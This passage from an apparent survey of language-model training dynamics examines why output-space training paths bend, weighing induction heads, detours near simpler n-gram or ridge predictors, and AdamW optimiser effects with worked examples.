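influence of z = −(∇L(z))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f

∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, and ∇f is the gradient of a measure of how well the head performs induction. Both gradients are taken only with respect to the head's parameters. A training step on z moves these parameters against ∇L(z), so the influence is positive if that step tends to improve the head. The matrix H describes the curvature of the loss, and its inverse accounts for the same push moving the parameters further in directions where the loss curves less.

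They then retrained Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million parameters over the period when induction heads form, keeping the original settings, random seeds and data order. In some runs they ignored the most influential texts, which made up at most 10 per cent of the total, and in others they inserted extra copies of them. Ignoring these texts delayed or weakened the heads, and repeating them made the heads form sooner. Ignoring or repeating the same number of randomly chosen texts had little effect.

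In-context learning changed in the same direction as the heads. Chen, Luo and Pan call this direct causal evidence for the link between the two. Their experiment complements the smeared-key experiment because it intervenes differently and uses standard models.

But the most influential texts were highly repetitive. They included documents in markup formats such as XML and LaTeX, and meaningless strings of repeated characters. Any mechanism that exploits repetition helps a model predict text like this. Although the influence calculation considers a single head, training on the text updates the whole model. The comparison with random texts controls for the amount of data but not for how repetitive it is, so another mechanism could account for some of the change in in-context learning.

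The heads ended up similarly strong whether Chen, Luo and Pan removed or repeated the influential texts. They conclude that these texts mainly affect how fast the heads form, and that the heads themselves result from the training data as a whole. The method is therefore better suited to changing when the heads form than to preventing them. It would be a good way to test whether the timing of the bend changes too, but changes in head scores and in-context learning don't answer that question. Extra repetitive text might also change the path's direction directly, even if the heads formed at the same time.

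### Removing heads and measuring the losses

Removing a head from a model, or ablating it, shows which losses depend on it at that moment. Olsson and colleagues report more than 50,000 such tests on their small models, covering saved checkpoints from the whole of training. The main version of the test has three steps:

1. Run the complete model and save the attention weights of every head.
2. Run it again with one head's output set to zero, while forcing the other heads to use their saved weights.
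3. Subtract the original losses on the 10,000 fixed tokens from the new ones.

Saving the attention weights makes the results easier to interpret, but it hides the contribution of previous-token heads, which are one half of the induction circuit. These heads change where the induction head attends. Because the second step reuses the saved weights, the induction head can still find the right token after a previous-token head is removed. A small effect from removing a previous-token head therefore doesn't mean that the head was unimportant. Olsson and colleagues also ran a version that lets the attention weights change.

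#### The before-and-after vector

One use of these ablations bears more directly on the bend than any other evidence, because it takes place in the same space of losses as the path. Olsson and colleagues subtracted a model's losses at the start of the phase change from its losses at the end. They scaled the result to length one and called it the before-and-after vector, d. They then compared it with the effect of removing each head:

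head's score = d · (losses without the head − losses with the head)

A negative score means that removing the head tends to undo the phase change, and induction heads had negative scores. So the heads appear during the phase change and also contribute to the difference in losses between its beginning and end.

However, a head that helps equally with every prediction will also have a negative score, because most losses fall during the phase change. The bend is only the part of the movement that departs from the path's earlier direction, so one could isolate it by removing the part of d that points in the earlier direction. The table applies this correction, which is not in the paper, to the invented losses from earlier in this section.

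| Head removed | Loss with nothing to copy | Loss where text repeats | Loss where pattern breaks | Score against d | Score against the bend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction head | 0 | +0.5 | −0.1 | −0.50 | −0.45 |
| Generally useful head | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | −0.29 | 0 |

In the example, the earlier direction lowers all three losses equally. Over the phase change, the losses move by −0.2, −1.2 and +0.2, which average −0.4. Subtracting that average leaves a sideways movement of +0.2, −0.8 and +0.6. The generally useful head has no effect along this sideways direction, while the induction head still has most of its score.

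The published scores therefore show that induction heads contribute to the overall change in losses, but not how much of that contribution is part of the bend. A large share is plausible because the token-level changes in the *Harry Potter* passage mostly involved repetition, and a general improvement would not have raised the loss on "Mrs Potter".

#### Exceptions and limits

Olsson and colleagues list two unexplained results that don't fit the simple account. In the six-layer attention-only model, a head that is not an induction head develops during the second half of training, and removing it has an effect like reversing the phase change. In the six-layer model with MLPs, removing one induction head changes in-context learning in the opposite direction from usual. The late head develops too long after the phase change to have caused it, so an effect that resembles a reversal along the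 before-and-after vector doesn't by itself show that a head caused the phase change.

The ablation evidence about in-context learning itself is strongest in attention-only models. In these models, induction heads appear to produce almost all in-context learning from the start of the phase change to the end of training. The models' structure supports this conclusion because, apart from a rescaling, their output is the sum of the heads' contributions and a term that depends only on the current token. That term cannot use earlier text, so any in-context learning must come from the heads.

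MLPs make ablations harder to interpret. Removing a head changes the input to later MLPs, which can disrupt them even if the head did nothing useful. Conversely, two heads may provide the same information, so removing either one makes little difference. Olsson and colleagues regard the ablations as convincing for attention-only models but only suggestive for models with MLPs.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, describes a more general limit of ablation. Removing an induction head from a finished model shows that the model now needs the head, but not that the circuit's formation caused the ability to develop. Olsson and colleagues reduce this problem by ablating heads throughout training, but each ablation tests only one checkpoint and doesn't show how training would have continued without the head. The smeared-key and data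 experiments address that more directly because they change when the heads form.

### Do the results extend to larger models?

Olsson and colleagues did not ablate the attention heads of their full-scale models. A larger model has more heads, and testing each one takes more compute, so they estimate that the total compute grows as the number of parameters to the power of 1.33. Going from 13 million parameters to 13 billion would multiply it by about 10,000. For the largest models, they argue mainly from resemblance to the small ones. In both, induction heads form, in-context learning improves by a similar amount, and the PCA paths look alike.

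Olsson and colleagues also tested individual heads in their 13-billion-parameter model. Some heads that pass the behavioural test for induction also do more abstract things. One attends to the matching words when a sentence appears in several languages. Another attends to earlier examples of the same category, with about 65 per cent of its attention on the right places. These heads could affect many more losses than exact copying would. But the examples come from the trained model, so they don't show that the heads had these abilities when the path bent.

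The main alternative they consider involves other "composition heads", which also rely on information from heads in earlier layers. Large models have room for many kinds, and if all of them form in the same window of training, the other kinds could together matter more than induction heads. The smeared-key experiment cannot rule this out for large models, because its published versions used models with at most two layers.

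#### When the heads form

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, measures when induction heads form in three larger public models: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. Xu selected checkpoints roughly evenly spaced in log time, and counted a head as an induction head if it gave the correct earlier token at least 50 times as much attention as a baseline calculated from the other tokens.

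In all three models, induction and previous-token heads appear within the first 0.3 to 2.1 per cent of training. These percentages correspond to different amounts of text because the models trained for very different lengths of time.

| Model | Total training | What the checkpoints show about induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 300 billion tokens | Present by 6.3 billion tokens at the latest |
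| OLMo 1B | 3,048 billion tokens | Dated to 23 billion; previous checkpoint examined at 10 billion |
| OLMoE | 5,117 billion tokens | Present at 20 billion, the first public checkpoint |

The date for Pythia is compatible with the window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. OLMoE's heads may have formed at any time before 20 billion tokens. OLMo's date is well after the window, but Aoyama and colleagues thought that the heads in OLMo models had probably formed by 4 billion tokens. Both dates could be right if the heads began to form early but took much longer to pass Xu's threshold.

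Xu reports when the heads formed but not whether the models' paths bend at the same time. If induction heads cause the bend, OLMo's path might bend after more tokens than the paths of Olsson and colleagues' models. A bend in OLMo's path at 3 billion tokens would be hard to attribute to heads that formed after 10 billion, unless a more sensitive measure showed that the heads had begun to form earlier.

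#### Which heads, and what else forms with them

The heads that make up the induction circuit also change during training. Xu compared the heads that pass the test when the circuit forms with those that pass it at the end. Only about a third of the heads that passed at either checkpoint passed at both, yet about two-thirds of the final heads had already passed when the circuit formed. Both can be true if more heads pass at formation than at the end. For example, if 20 heads pass at formation and 12 at the end, with 8 in common, those 8 are two-thirds of the final heads but only a third of the 24 heads that passed at either checkpoint.

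Ablations of finished models are even less informative about the early bend because some early induction heads change roles later in training. Some become attention sinks, which direct much of their attention to the first token regardless of the text. According to Xu, removing these heads no longer affects induction. Others become duplicate-token heads, which attend to an earlier copy of the current token. These still matter to the circuit, although they no longer pass the test for induction heads. To find out which heads caused a bend, researchers would have to remove heads from checkpoints close to it.

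Attention sinks are another possible cause of the early bend in Pythia. None of the 128 heads in Pythia 1B is a sink at 1.1 billion tokens, but 14 are at 6.3 billion, the next checkpoint Xu examined. Sinks and induction heads could therefore both form in the window of the pivot. However, it is unclear how much sinks change a model's predictions, so they may have little effect on the path.

In OLMo 1B, most sink heads appear long after the induction heads form. Their share of all heads jumps from 7 to 70 per cent between 117 and 264 billion tokens. A bend in the model's outputs at around 20 billion tokens would therefore be hard to attribute to attention sinks.

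## Does the path bend because the model first approaches a simpler solution?

A path may bend partly because the model first approaches a simple way of predicting, such as guessing from the frequencies of short word sequences, and then leaves it for a better one. If so, the distance between the model's outputs and the simple predictor's outputs falls and then rises, which researchers can check without PCA.

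The distance to the easy predictor can fall and then rise without the path bending, though. Suppose a path runs straight from (0, 0) to (4, 0), and the predictor is at (2, 2). The distance falls from 2.83 to 2, then rises back to 2.83. But a path that comes within 0.5 of the predictor must move at least 1.5 away from the straight line. To show a detour, researchers therefore need to show that the path comes closer to the predictor than a straight path would. To show that the predictor causes the detour, they also have to change how good a solution it is and see whether the path changes too. The clearest experiment of this kind uses small transformers and an artificial task.

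### Two ways to solve the same regression problems

Carroll and colleagues trained 24 two-layer transformers, each with 2.65 million parameters, on linear regression. Each training sequence is generated from a hidden vector t of eight numbers, called the task. The sequence contains 16 pairs (x, y), where x is a random vector and y is t·x plus noise. The model has to predict each y from its x and the earlier pairs, so it must work out the task from the context.

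The models differ in M, the number of tasks in their training data. Carroll and colleagues drew one long list of random tasks and gave each model the first M, so all the models share the first task. M ranges from 1 to 32,768, and one additional model was trained on a new task for every sequence.

Raventós and colleagues had already identified two predictors that fully trained models of this kind can resemble. Ridge regression estimates the task from the earlier pairs alone:

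estimated task = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹XᵀY

The rows of X are the earlier inputs, Y lists the earlier outputs, and σ² is the variance of the noise, here 0.125. The σ² term keeps the estimate near zero when there are few pairs. Ridge is the best possible predictor when every sequence has a new random task.

The other predictor, called dMMSE (discrete minimum mean squared error), memorises the M training tasks and takes a weighted average of them:

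weight of task m ∝ exp(−(sum of its squared errors on the earlier pairs) / 2σ²)

This is the best possible predictor when the M tasks are the only ones that ever occur.

A one-dimensional example shows how ridge and the memorising predictor differ. Suppose the only training tasks are +1 and −1, and the context so far contains one pair, x = 1 and y = 0.8. Ridge estimates the task as 0.8/1.125, or 0.71. The memorising predictor estimates 1.00, because the task −1 would require an error of 1.8, which is extremely unlikely. If the sequence comes from the task +1, memorising gives the better answer. If it comes from an unfamiliar task of 0.8, ridge gets closer to 0.8 as more pairs arrive, while the memorising predictor stays at 1. With more training tasks (larger M), the memorised tasks cover the space more densely and the two predictors agree more, so a model gains less by memorising.

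### The detour in the joint plot

Carroll and colleagues fitted one joint PCA to the predictions of all 24 models on sequences from the shared first task. They then calculated the predictions of ridge and each memorising predictor on the same sequences and added them to the plot. PC2 separated ridge from the memorising predictors, even though the axes were fitted without them.

| Number of tasks, M | Path in the plot | Loss on unfamiliar tasks |
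|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | Fairly direct to the memorising predictor | At most a partial dip |
| 16 to 128 | Towards ridge, then away to the memorising predictor | Falls towards that of ridge, then rises |
| 182 and 256 | Ends between the two | Falls, then partly rises |
| 362 and above | Direct to ridge, where it stays | Falls towards that of ridge and stays low |

They call the detour in the second row "transient ridge". In these runs, the PC2 score turns at the step where the loss on unfamiliar tasks is lowest, which is step 2,570 for M = 16 and step 14,700 for M = 128. This step moves by only 730 between M = 16 and M = 46, but by 5,900 between M = 46 and M = 64.

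All the models started from the same initial parameters and had the same learning-rate schedule, which rises for the first 50,000 steps and then stays constant. Every turn from M = 16 to M = 128 therefore happens during warm-up. The schedule may well affect when each turn happens, but it cannot by itself explain why the turn comes nearly six times later in one run than in another. By the earlier standards for timing evidence, this is a successful shift test. Its weaknesses are that there is only one run for each M, and that changing M alters the training data and moves the memorising predictor as well as changing how well ridge performs.

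The first two components account for only 27.5 per cent of the variance, so a path that looks close to ridge in their plane could be far from it in other directions. Carroll and colleagues therefore also measured each model's distance from both predictors using all 8,192 predictions.

Because PCA gives Lissajous curves even for random paths, Carroll and colleagues rely on the reversal in the loss to interpret these turns. They measured that loss on sequences not used in the PCA. The models do get worse at unfamiliar tasks, whereas the model in the earlier two-skill example did not get worse at anything.

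The curves also depend on how the checkpoints are spaced. Spacing them evenly in log time gave much the same curves as the mixture in the main analysis. When they are spaced evenly in steps, only 26 of about 1,500 checkpoints come before the turn at M = 16, so the principal components mostly describe what happens later. But the reversal in the loss doesn't depend on which checkpoints go into the PCA.

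PC2 depends most on predictions for which the model has seen two to four earlier pairs. This makes sense because a few pairs can identify one of 128 known tasks but are too few to determine eight unknown numbers. Three smaller versions of the transformer gave similar results.

### Why would training go by way of ridge?

The memorising predictor has a lower loss on the training data for every finite M, so it isn't obvious why a model would approach ridge at all. Carroll and colleagues suggest that training involves a trade-off between loss and complexity, and that the balance changes as training goes on. They take the idea from Bayesian statistics, where the preference for one solution over another depends on the amount of data, n. Leaving out smaller terms, each solution has a cost:

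cost = n × loss + λ × ln n

Here λ is the local learning coefficient, the measure of complexity that Hoogland and colleagues used to divide training into stages. The solution with the lower sum of loss and complexity terms is more probable. The loss term grows faster than the complexity term, so a simple but inaccurate solution can be more probable at first and less probable later.

Suppose the simple solution's loss is 0.01 higher than the complex solution's and its λ is 10 lower. With 1,000 samples, the lower λ reduces its free energy by 69, while the higher loss adds 10. With 100,000 samples, these figures are 115 and 1,000. The complex solution has the lower free energy above about 9,100 samples. If the difference in loss is half as large and the difference in λ twice as large, that threshold rises to about 43,000.

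A larger M should have this kind of effect, because it narrows the accuracy gap between ridge and the memorising solution and gives the memorising solution more to store. At small M, the memorising solution is more accurate and simpler, so a model should go straight to it. At intermediate M, the model should approach ridge and then leave, with later departures as M grows. The plot matches these predictions.

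Carroll and colleagues checked both parts of the trade-off. The difference in loss between the two predictors does shrink as M grows. The estimated complexity of the models that end up memorising rises with M, and it passes that of ridge at about the M where the detours begin. This is reasonable support for the account, but several things remain unexplained:

- The estimated complexity of the memorising models stops rising above M = 32, although the turn moves from step 3,180 to step 14,700 between M = 32 and M = 128. The shrinking difference in loss could account for this delay, but growing complexity apparently doesn't.
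- These complexity estimates come from fully trained models, which may differ from the solutions that guided the path earlier. When Carroll and colleagues measured complexity during training, it rose sharply near the turn for some of the smaller intermediate values of M. For larger ones the rise was weaker or absent.
- The Bayesian formula implies that every model with a finite M should leave ridge eventually. The models with 362 tasks or more stayed there until training ended at step 150,000. Carroll and colleagues consider limited capacity, too little training and a loss of the ability to change, but don't settle on an explanation.
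- The optimiser takes small steps from one starting point and doesn't sample solutions in proportion to their probability. The theory therefore supplies an analogy for training, with no derivation of what the optimiser will do.

We can be fairly confident from the experiment that these models approach ridge and leave it, and that M controls whether and when they leave. The evidence for why they take this detour is weaker.

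*Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) suggests a more direct reason why a path might slow down near a simple solution. It studies a simplified two-layer transformer with two attention heads in its first layer, trained on an artificial language with five tokens, in which each token depends on the two before it. Early in training, both heads attend to the previous token, and the model predicts as if only that token mattered. The loss then stays level for a while. Later, one head shifts its attention to the token before that, and the model starts to use both tokens.

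According to the paper, simple predictors of this kind are near-stationary points, where the gradient of the loss is almost zero. The parameters therefore move very slowly until they leave the area around such a point. This explanation doesn't rely on a Bayesian analogy, but the architecture in the paper is much simpler than a language model's.

### Approaching and leaving n-gram predictors

Real language has no exact counterpart to ridge, but n-gram predictors are a natural substitute. A unigram predictor uses each token's overall frequency as its probability, whatever came before. A bigram predictor uses how often each token follows the current one, and longer n-grams use more of the preceding text.

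The expectation that models learn these in order comes from research on images. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) found in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* that image classifiers first rely on simple statistics of their inputs, such as means and covariances, and use more complicated ones only later. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to text in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, and proved that n-gram frequencies in text correspond mathematically to these statistics in images.

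For the test on text, Belrose and colleagues generated artificial sequences from the n-gram frequencies of the Pile, the training text of the Pythia models. A unigram sequence is a random string in which common tokens appear often, and a bigram sequence is plausible from one token to the next but has no longer-range structure. The researchers measured the loss of Pythia checkpoints on these sequences. The lowest possible average loss is 2.89 bits per byte on unigram text and 2.04 on bigram text. A model's loss above the unigram minimum measures how far its predictions on unigram text are from the unigram predictor's.

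The loss on both unigram and bigram text fell steeply and reached a low point between steps 64 and 256, earlier for unigrams. It then rose until about step 1,024, though by less than it had fallen, before falling again. Different random seeds gave nearly the same curves. On sequences built from three-token frequencies, the loss levelled off at about the same stage but didn't rise.

One would expect the rise if a model approaches n-gram predictors and then leaves them. The second fall seems to have a different cause. Belrose and colleagues found that in later checkpoints of the 12-billion-parameter model, the loss declined along each sequence. They suggest that the model learns from the context what kind of random text it is reading. If so, the later model behaves like an n-gram predictor only on n-gram text, so the second fall doesn't mean that it returns to n-gram prediction on ordinary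 text.

#### The same stages in other kinds of model

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compares language models with n-gram predictors on natural sentences. It covers 1,418 checkpoints, including checkpoints of Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. For each checkpoint, it correlates the model's log-probabilities for tens of thousands of words with those of n-gram predictors for n from 1 to 5.

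The correlation peaked first for single words, then for pairs, then for successively longer n-grams. As the correlation with longer n-grams rose, the correlation with shorter ones fell, and it fell further in larger models. Michaelov and colleagues note that this agrees with the results of Belrose and colleagues, who measured distance more directly by calculating the divergence between Pythia's predictions and those of unigram and bigram predictors. Correlation alone is weaker evidence of distance, because two predictors can be perfectly correlated and still give quite different probabilities.

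Michaelov and colleagues also fitted each checkpoint's predictions with a weighted sum of the word's frequency, its 5-gram probability and how similar its meaning is to the context. When the influence of word frequency peaked, this simple formula explained 86 to 98 per cent of the variance in the models' predictions. The weight on frequency then fell as the weight on 5-gram probability rose. The fit also got worse, especially for the largest models, which suggests that they had begun to use information that none of the three measures captures.

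Michaelov and colleagues trained six transformers, six Mamba models and six RWKV models on the same text in the same order. Mamba and RWKV process a text in order and carry a summary of it forward, without attention heads that access individual earlier tokens. From step 80 onwards, the predictions of all 18 models correlated with one another at 0.93 or higher, and all the models went through the same n-gram stages. A model can therefore approach and leave the simplest n-gram predictors without ordinary induction heads, though it might still learn to copy repeated sequences in some other way.

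#### Does the timing match the pivot?

Pythia trains on 2.1 million tokens per step, so its loss on unigram and bigram text reaches its low points between about 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens, then stops rising at about 2.1 billion. Olsson and colleagues placed the pivot of their own models between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. The point where the model is closest to a unigram or bigram predictor therefore seems too early to be the pivot.

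The comparison is rough, because the number of tokens doesn't determine when these stages occur. Michaelov and colleagues found that models trained with about 0.5 million tokens per step generally entered the stages after fewer steps than Pythia, and so after far fewer tokens. A model may also move away from a bigram predictor before it moves away from one based on three or four tokens. In the small language model of Hoogland and colleagues, the first bend came near step 7,000, shortly after the stage in which the model learned sequences of three or four tokens. This timing fits fairly well with the model moving away from a longer n-gram predictor.

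The one-layer attention-only models of Olsson and colleagues are little more than bigram tables with some skip-trigrams, so they must also move towards simple n-gram predictors. Yet their paths have no pivot. Approaching an n-gram predictor is therefore not enough to bend the path. The path must also move away from that predictor in a way that one-layer models can't.

Learning gradually longer n-grams may not produce a sharp bend. If a model learned pairs, then triples, then longer sequences, and each stage moved it a similar distance in an unrelated direction, its plotted path would look like that of a random walk, with no sharp bend.

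### Reversals inside the model

Some internal properties of language models also change in one direction and then the other, which makes it more plausible that training involves real detours. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, studied the final internal vector that a model computes for a text, just before it predicts the next token. They collected these vectors for many texts at each checkpoint and measured how many directions the vectors occupy. If pᵢ is the share of the variance along direction i, the effective rank is:

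effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Two directions with equal shares of the variance give an effective rank of 2. If one of them has 90 per cent, the effective rank is only 1.4.

In both OLMo and Pythia models, the effective rank went through three phases while the loss fell almost steadily. It dropped quickly during learning-rate warm-up, then grew two- or threefold, and later shrank again as the variance became concentrated in fewer directions. Li and colleagues call these the warm-up, entropy-seeking and compression-seeking phases.

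They also compared Pythia's answers to trivia questions with those of an "infinity-gram" predictor, which finds the longest ending of the current text that also occurs in the training data and predicts from what followed it there. That ending had four tokens or fewer in 72 per cent of cases. Pythia's answers matched the predictor's more closely as the effective rank expanded, and the match peaked late in that phase. It then stayed level or declined slightly, even though the models kept getting better at answering questions.

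The decline is slight, whereas Michaelov and colleagues found that models clearly move away from unigrams. A model can move well away from a predictor based on single words while staying fairly close to one that uses the longest available match, so whether it "leaves a simpler solution" depends a good deal on which simpler solution we compare it with.

The three phases are also not bends in the training path, because effective rank measures the spread of vectors within one checkpoint and could rise and fall even if the path of checkpoints were straight. Li and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational.

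They did, however, reproduce the phases in a very simple model that classifies inputs using linear features and has no attention heads. Common classes separate first, and the features then spread out. When rarer classes separate later, the model has to reuse the directions it already has, so the effective rank shrinks. This final phase disappeared when all classes were equally common or when there were as many features as classes. Neither is true of language models, where some tokens are far more common than others and the vocabulary has many more tokens than the internal vectors have dimensions. Induction heads are therefore not necessary for this kind of reversal.

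#### Neurons that form and disappear

Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) describe a more concrete case of unlearning in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*. They searched a 70-million-parameter Pythia model for context neurons, which are single neurons whose activity indicates what kind of text the model is processing. At some point in training, 229 neurons distinguished German from English with an F1 score of at least 0.85. The F1 score combines the share of German texts a neuron detects with the share of its detections that are correct, and its maximum is 1.

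Most of these neurons formed around checkpoint 10 and had lost the ability by about checkpoint 15. If the untrained model is checkpoint 0, these are steps 512 and 5,000, or about 1 and 10 billion tokens. This loss therefore overlaps in time with the pivot.

It probably didn't bend the path much, though. Quirke and colleagues replaced each neuron's activity with its average on English text, and for most of the neurons this had no noticeable effect on the loss. The path is made of losses, so a change that doesn't affect them cannot bend it. Several neurons might do the same job, so replacing one at a time could understate their combined effect, but there is no sign that the group mattered early in training.

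The neuron that mattered most could already detect German early on, but removing it raised the loss on German text by only 0.4 per cent at checkpoint 20, compared with over 10 per cent at checkpoint 100. The model learned to predict many common German three-token sequences at about checkpoint 10 without using this neuron, then gradually came to depend on it while the predictions stayed much the same. Quirke and colleagues suggest that learning-rate warm-up may partly explain why so much formed at once around checkpoint 10.

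### Induction heads as the way out

The two explanations of the bend can both be true. An n-gram predictor uses counts from the training data, whereas an induction head uses the current text. If a model has been approaching an n-gram predictor, its predictions will move away from that predictor's when induction heads form, mostly on tokens where the text repeats itself. The approach to the n-gram predictor would then explain the path's direction before the bend, and the formation of induction heads would explain its direction afterwards.

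Induction heads can themselves act as n-gram predictors, using counts from the context. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) analyses how two-layer transformers do this in random sequences where each token depends on the few before it. Suppose a text contains "old cat sat" and "young cat ran", and then reaches "old cat" again. A head that counts only full matches predicts "sat", while one that also gives some weight to partial matches predicts mostly "sat" and sometimes "ran". In the experiments, strict matching reproduced the raw counts in the context, which are unreliable when there are few matches. Softer matching, adjusted to the position in the text, came close to the best possible predictor.

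The order of events also fits a combined account. Michaelov and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that induction heads form only after a model has learned to predict the n-grams in its training data. In Pythia, induction heads start to form near step 390, according to the formula of Aoyama and colleagues. This is after the loss on unigram and bigram text reaches its low points and before the end of the rise.

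Besides forming induction heads, a model can move away from unigram or bigram prediction by learning longer n-grams or grammar. The results of Belrose and colleagues suggest that longer n-grams were probably more important than induction heads at first. If mistaken copying had caused the rise in loss on random text, the loss should have grown along each sequence, because later tokens have more earlier matches to copy from. In early checkpoints of the 12-billion-parameter model, the loss instead grew only over the first few tokens and then stayed roughly even. This would happen if the model mistakenly used the last few tokens of a random string to predict the next one. Belrose and colleagues published the loss by token position for only six checkpoints of one model, so their results don't rule out a contribution from copying.

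The most plausible sequence is therefore that a model first moves away from the simplest n-gram predictors as it learns longer ones, and then moves away from n-gram predictors in general because it forms induction heads. Only the second move happens at the right time to explain the pivot, and only the second would be largely missing from one-layer models. The n-gram predictors may also have no influence on the path, which may simply pass them on its way elsewhere.

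### Experiments that could separate the two accounts

A first step would be to add n-gram predictors to the plots of language models, as Carroll and colleagues did with ridge. A bigram or trigram predictor has a loss on each of the 10,000 tokens that Olsson and colleagues used, so it has a position in the same space as the checkpoints. If the model takes a detour, the path should point towards one of these predictors before the bend and come closer to it than a straight route would. This test would need distances measured in the full space, not in the plot.

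Removing heads near the bend would show whether they are the way out. Let m be the loss vector of a checkpoint just after the bend, m′ the loss vector of the same checkpoint without its induction heads, and g that of the n-gram predictor. The quantity to calculate is:

(m′ − m) · (g − m) / |g − m|

A clearly positive value means that removing the heads moves the model back towards the n-gram predictor. This would need to be compared with the effect of removing other heads, since almost any damage makes a model less accurate and might push it in the same general direction. If removing induction heads undid the bend but brought the model no closer to any n-gram predictor, the bend would depend on the heads but probably not on the simpler solution.

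The timing of induction heads can also change independently. Chen, Luo and Pan delayed the heads in Pythia by leaving out the most repetitive training texts. If induction heads cause the model to move away from the n-gram predictor, the models in those runs should stay near it for longer and their paths should bend later. If the models moved away at the usual time and their paths still bent, something else would be causing the move.

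The reverse experiment would keep the timing of the induction heads fixed and change the simpler solution, as Carroll and colleagues did by changing M. Artificial languages would suit this, because researchers can control how well short sequences predict the next token. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) uses languages generated by tree-shaped grammars, and transformers trained on them first learn three-token sequences. Its mathematical analysis predicts the model's loss at that stage, so a researcher would know in advance where the simpler solution lies. If better n-gram predictors made the detour deeper while the induction heads formed at the same step, the simpler solution would be affecting the path independently of when the heads form.

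Michaelov and colleagues have released checkpoints for Mamba and RWKV, so the paths of these models can be compared with those of transformers without new training. Both models went through the n-gram stages without attention heads. A sharp bend in their paths would show that ordinary induction heads are not necessary for one, although it would leave open whether the models had learned to copy by other means. These runs cover only about 2 billion tokens, so a missing bend could simply mean that training stopped too soon.

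## Do the parameters bend too, and is the optimiser responsible?

The bends described so far in language models are all in their outputs. The optimiser changes the parameters, so if it causes the bends, its influence should be easiest to find in parameter space. There is little evidence from parameter space yet, and most of the structure found there would also appear in a random walk. However, the learning-rate schedule probably affects when early changes happen.

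### How one path can bend without the other

An induction head can make the output path bend even when the parameters move in a straight line at constant speed. Suppose a head attends over 500 earlier tokens, and the steady movement of its parameters raises the score of the correct token from 0 to 3, then 6, then 9, while the other scores stay at 0. The attention weight on the correct token rises from 0.2 per cent to 4, 45 and 94 per cent. Most of the change in the losses comes after the score passes 3, so the output path can bend there.

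The parameter path can also bend when the output path does not. For example, if a model's output is the sum of two parameters that go from (0, 0) to (1, 0) to (1, 1), the parameter path turns through a right angle while the output rises steadily from 0 to 1 to 2.

Parameters can even move without changing the outputs, as in the earlier example of the rotated residual stream. A bend in the parameters therefore may not explain a bend in the outputs, even if both happen at the same step.

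### How AdamW produces steady drift

Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each parameter against its gradient g, the slope of the loss along that parameter, by g times the learning rate η. AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, keeps two running averages for each parameter θ. Leaving out small corrections, its rule is:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

θ ← θ − η(m/√v + μθ)

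The first average, m, is the momentum. The second gives √v, the typical size of recent gradients, which AdamW uses to scale each parameter's step separately. The term μθ is weight decay, which pulls every parameter towards zero.

AdamW can turn a weak but consistent gradient into steady drift. Suppose one parameter's gradient is always 0.001 and another's alternates between 1 and −1. Under SGD, the first parameter moves by 0.001η per step, while the second moves back and forth by η. Under AdamW with β₁ = 0.9, the first moves by η per step, because AdamW divides the gradient by its typical size, which is also 0.001. The second moves back and forth by about 0.05η, because its gradients nearly cancel in the momentum. After 1,000 steps of AdamW, the first parameter has moved by 1,000η and the second is almost where it started.

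Xu attributes this effect to both momentum and scaling, but scaling is the more important difference. Momentum averages out noise over a few steps but matters much less over hundreds, because it only spreads each gradient's influence over roughly the next ten steps, and SGD adds up the same gradients anyway.

Weight decay also moves the parameters straight towards zero, and would do so even if every gradient were zero. After T steps, it has scaled the contribution of the initial parameters by a factor of about exp(−μ(η₁ + η₂ + … + η_T)).

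### One dominant direction in parameter space

For a single-author preprint of February 2026, Xu trained a transformer with 51 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, for 10,000 steps with each of two random seeds. A tenth of the training sequences instead contained a recall task, in which the model had to produce the value paired with a codeword. The training loss was the language loss plus the recall loss multiplied by a weight, which Xu doubled from 2 to 4 at step 4,000.

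In each of the model's eight blocks, PC1, which Xu calls the backbone, accounted for 78 to 81 per cent of the squared displacement from the start. The main direction changed during training, with PC1 for the first 4,000 steps about 71 degrees from PC1 for the remaining 6,000. Near step 5,100, the updates reversed direction along the PC1 of the whole run.

A random walk gives almost the same share for PC1. Xu's PCA is uncentred and measures displacement from the start, so the 61 per cent derived earlier for centred PCA doesn't apply. If the steps are perpendicular and have length one, the dot product of two displacements is the number of steps they share, which is the smaller of their step numbers. The PC1 score then follows a quarter of a sine wave, and component k accounts for 8/((2k − 1)²π²) of the total, which is 81 per cent for PC1.

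For some fits, Xu first scaled every displacement to length one. Component k of a random walk then accounts for a fraction 4/jₖ² of the total, where jₖ is the k-th zero of the Bessel function J₀. The table compares these values, which are not in the preprint, with the results for all blocks together.

| Measure | Seed 42 | Seed 271 | Random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC1 share, unscaled | 79.1% | 79.3% | 81.1% |
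| PC1 share, scaled | 71.4% | 71.7% | 69.2% |
| PC2 share, scaled | 12.1% | 11.8% | 13.1% |
| Cosine between early and late directions, ignoring sign | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0 |

The match is partly luck, because the real steps varied in length. The model was also learning throughout, with its language loss falling from about 10 to 1.2. But we can't conclude from an 80 per cent share that AdamW keeps the parameters on an unusually simple path. The agreement between the two seeds is also weak evidence for this, since random walks in so many dimensions give nearly identical shares every time.

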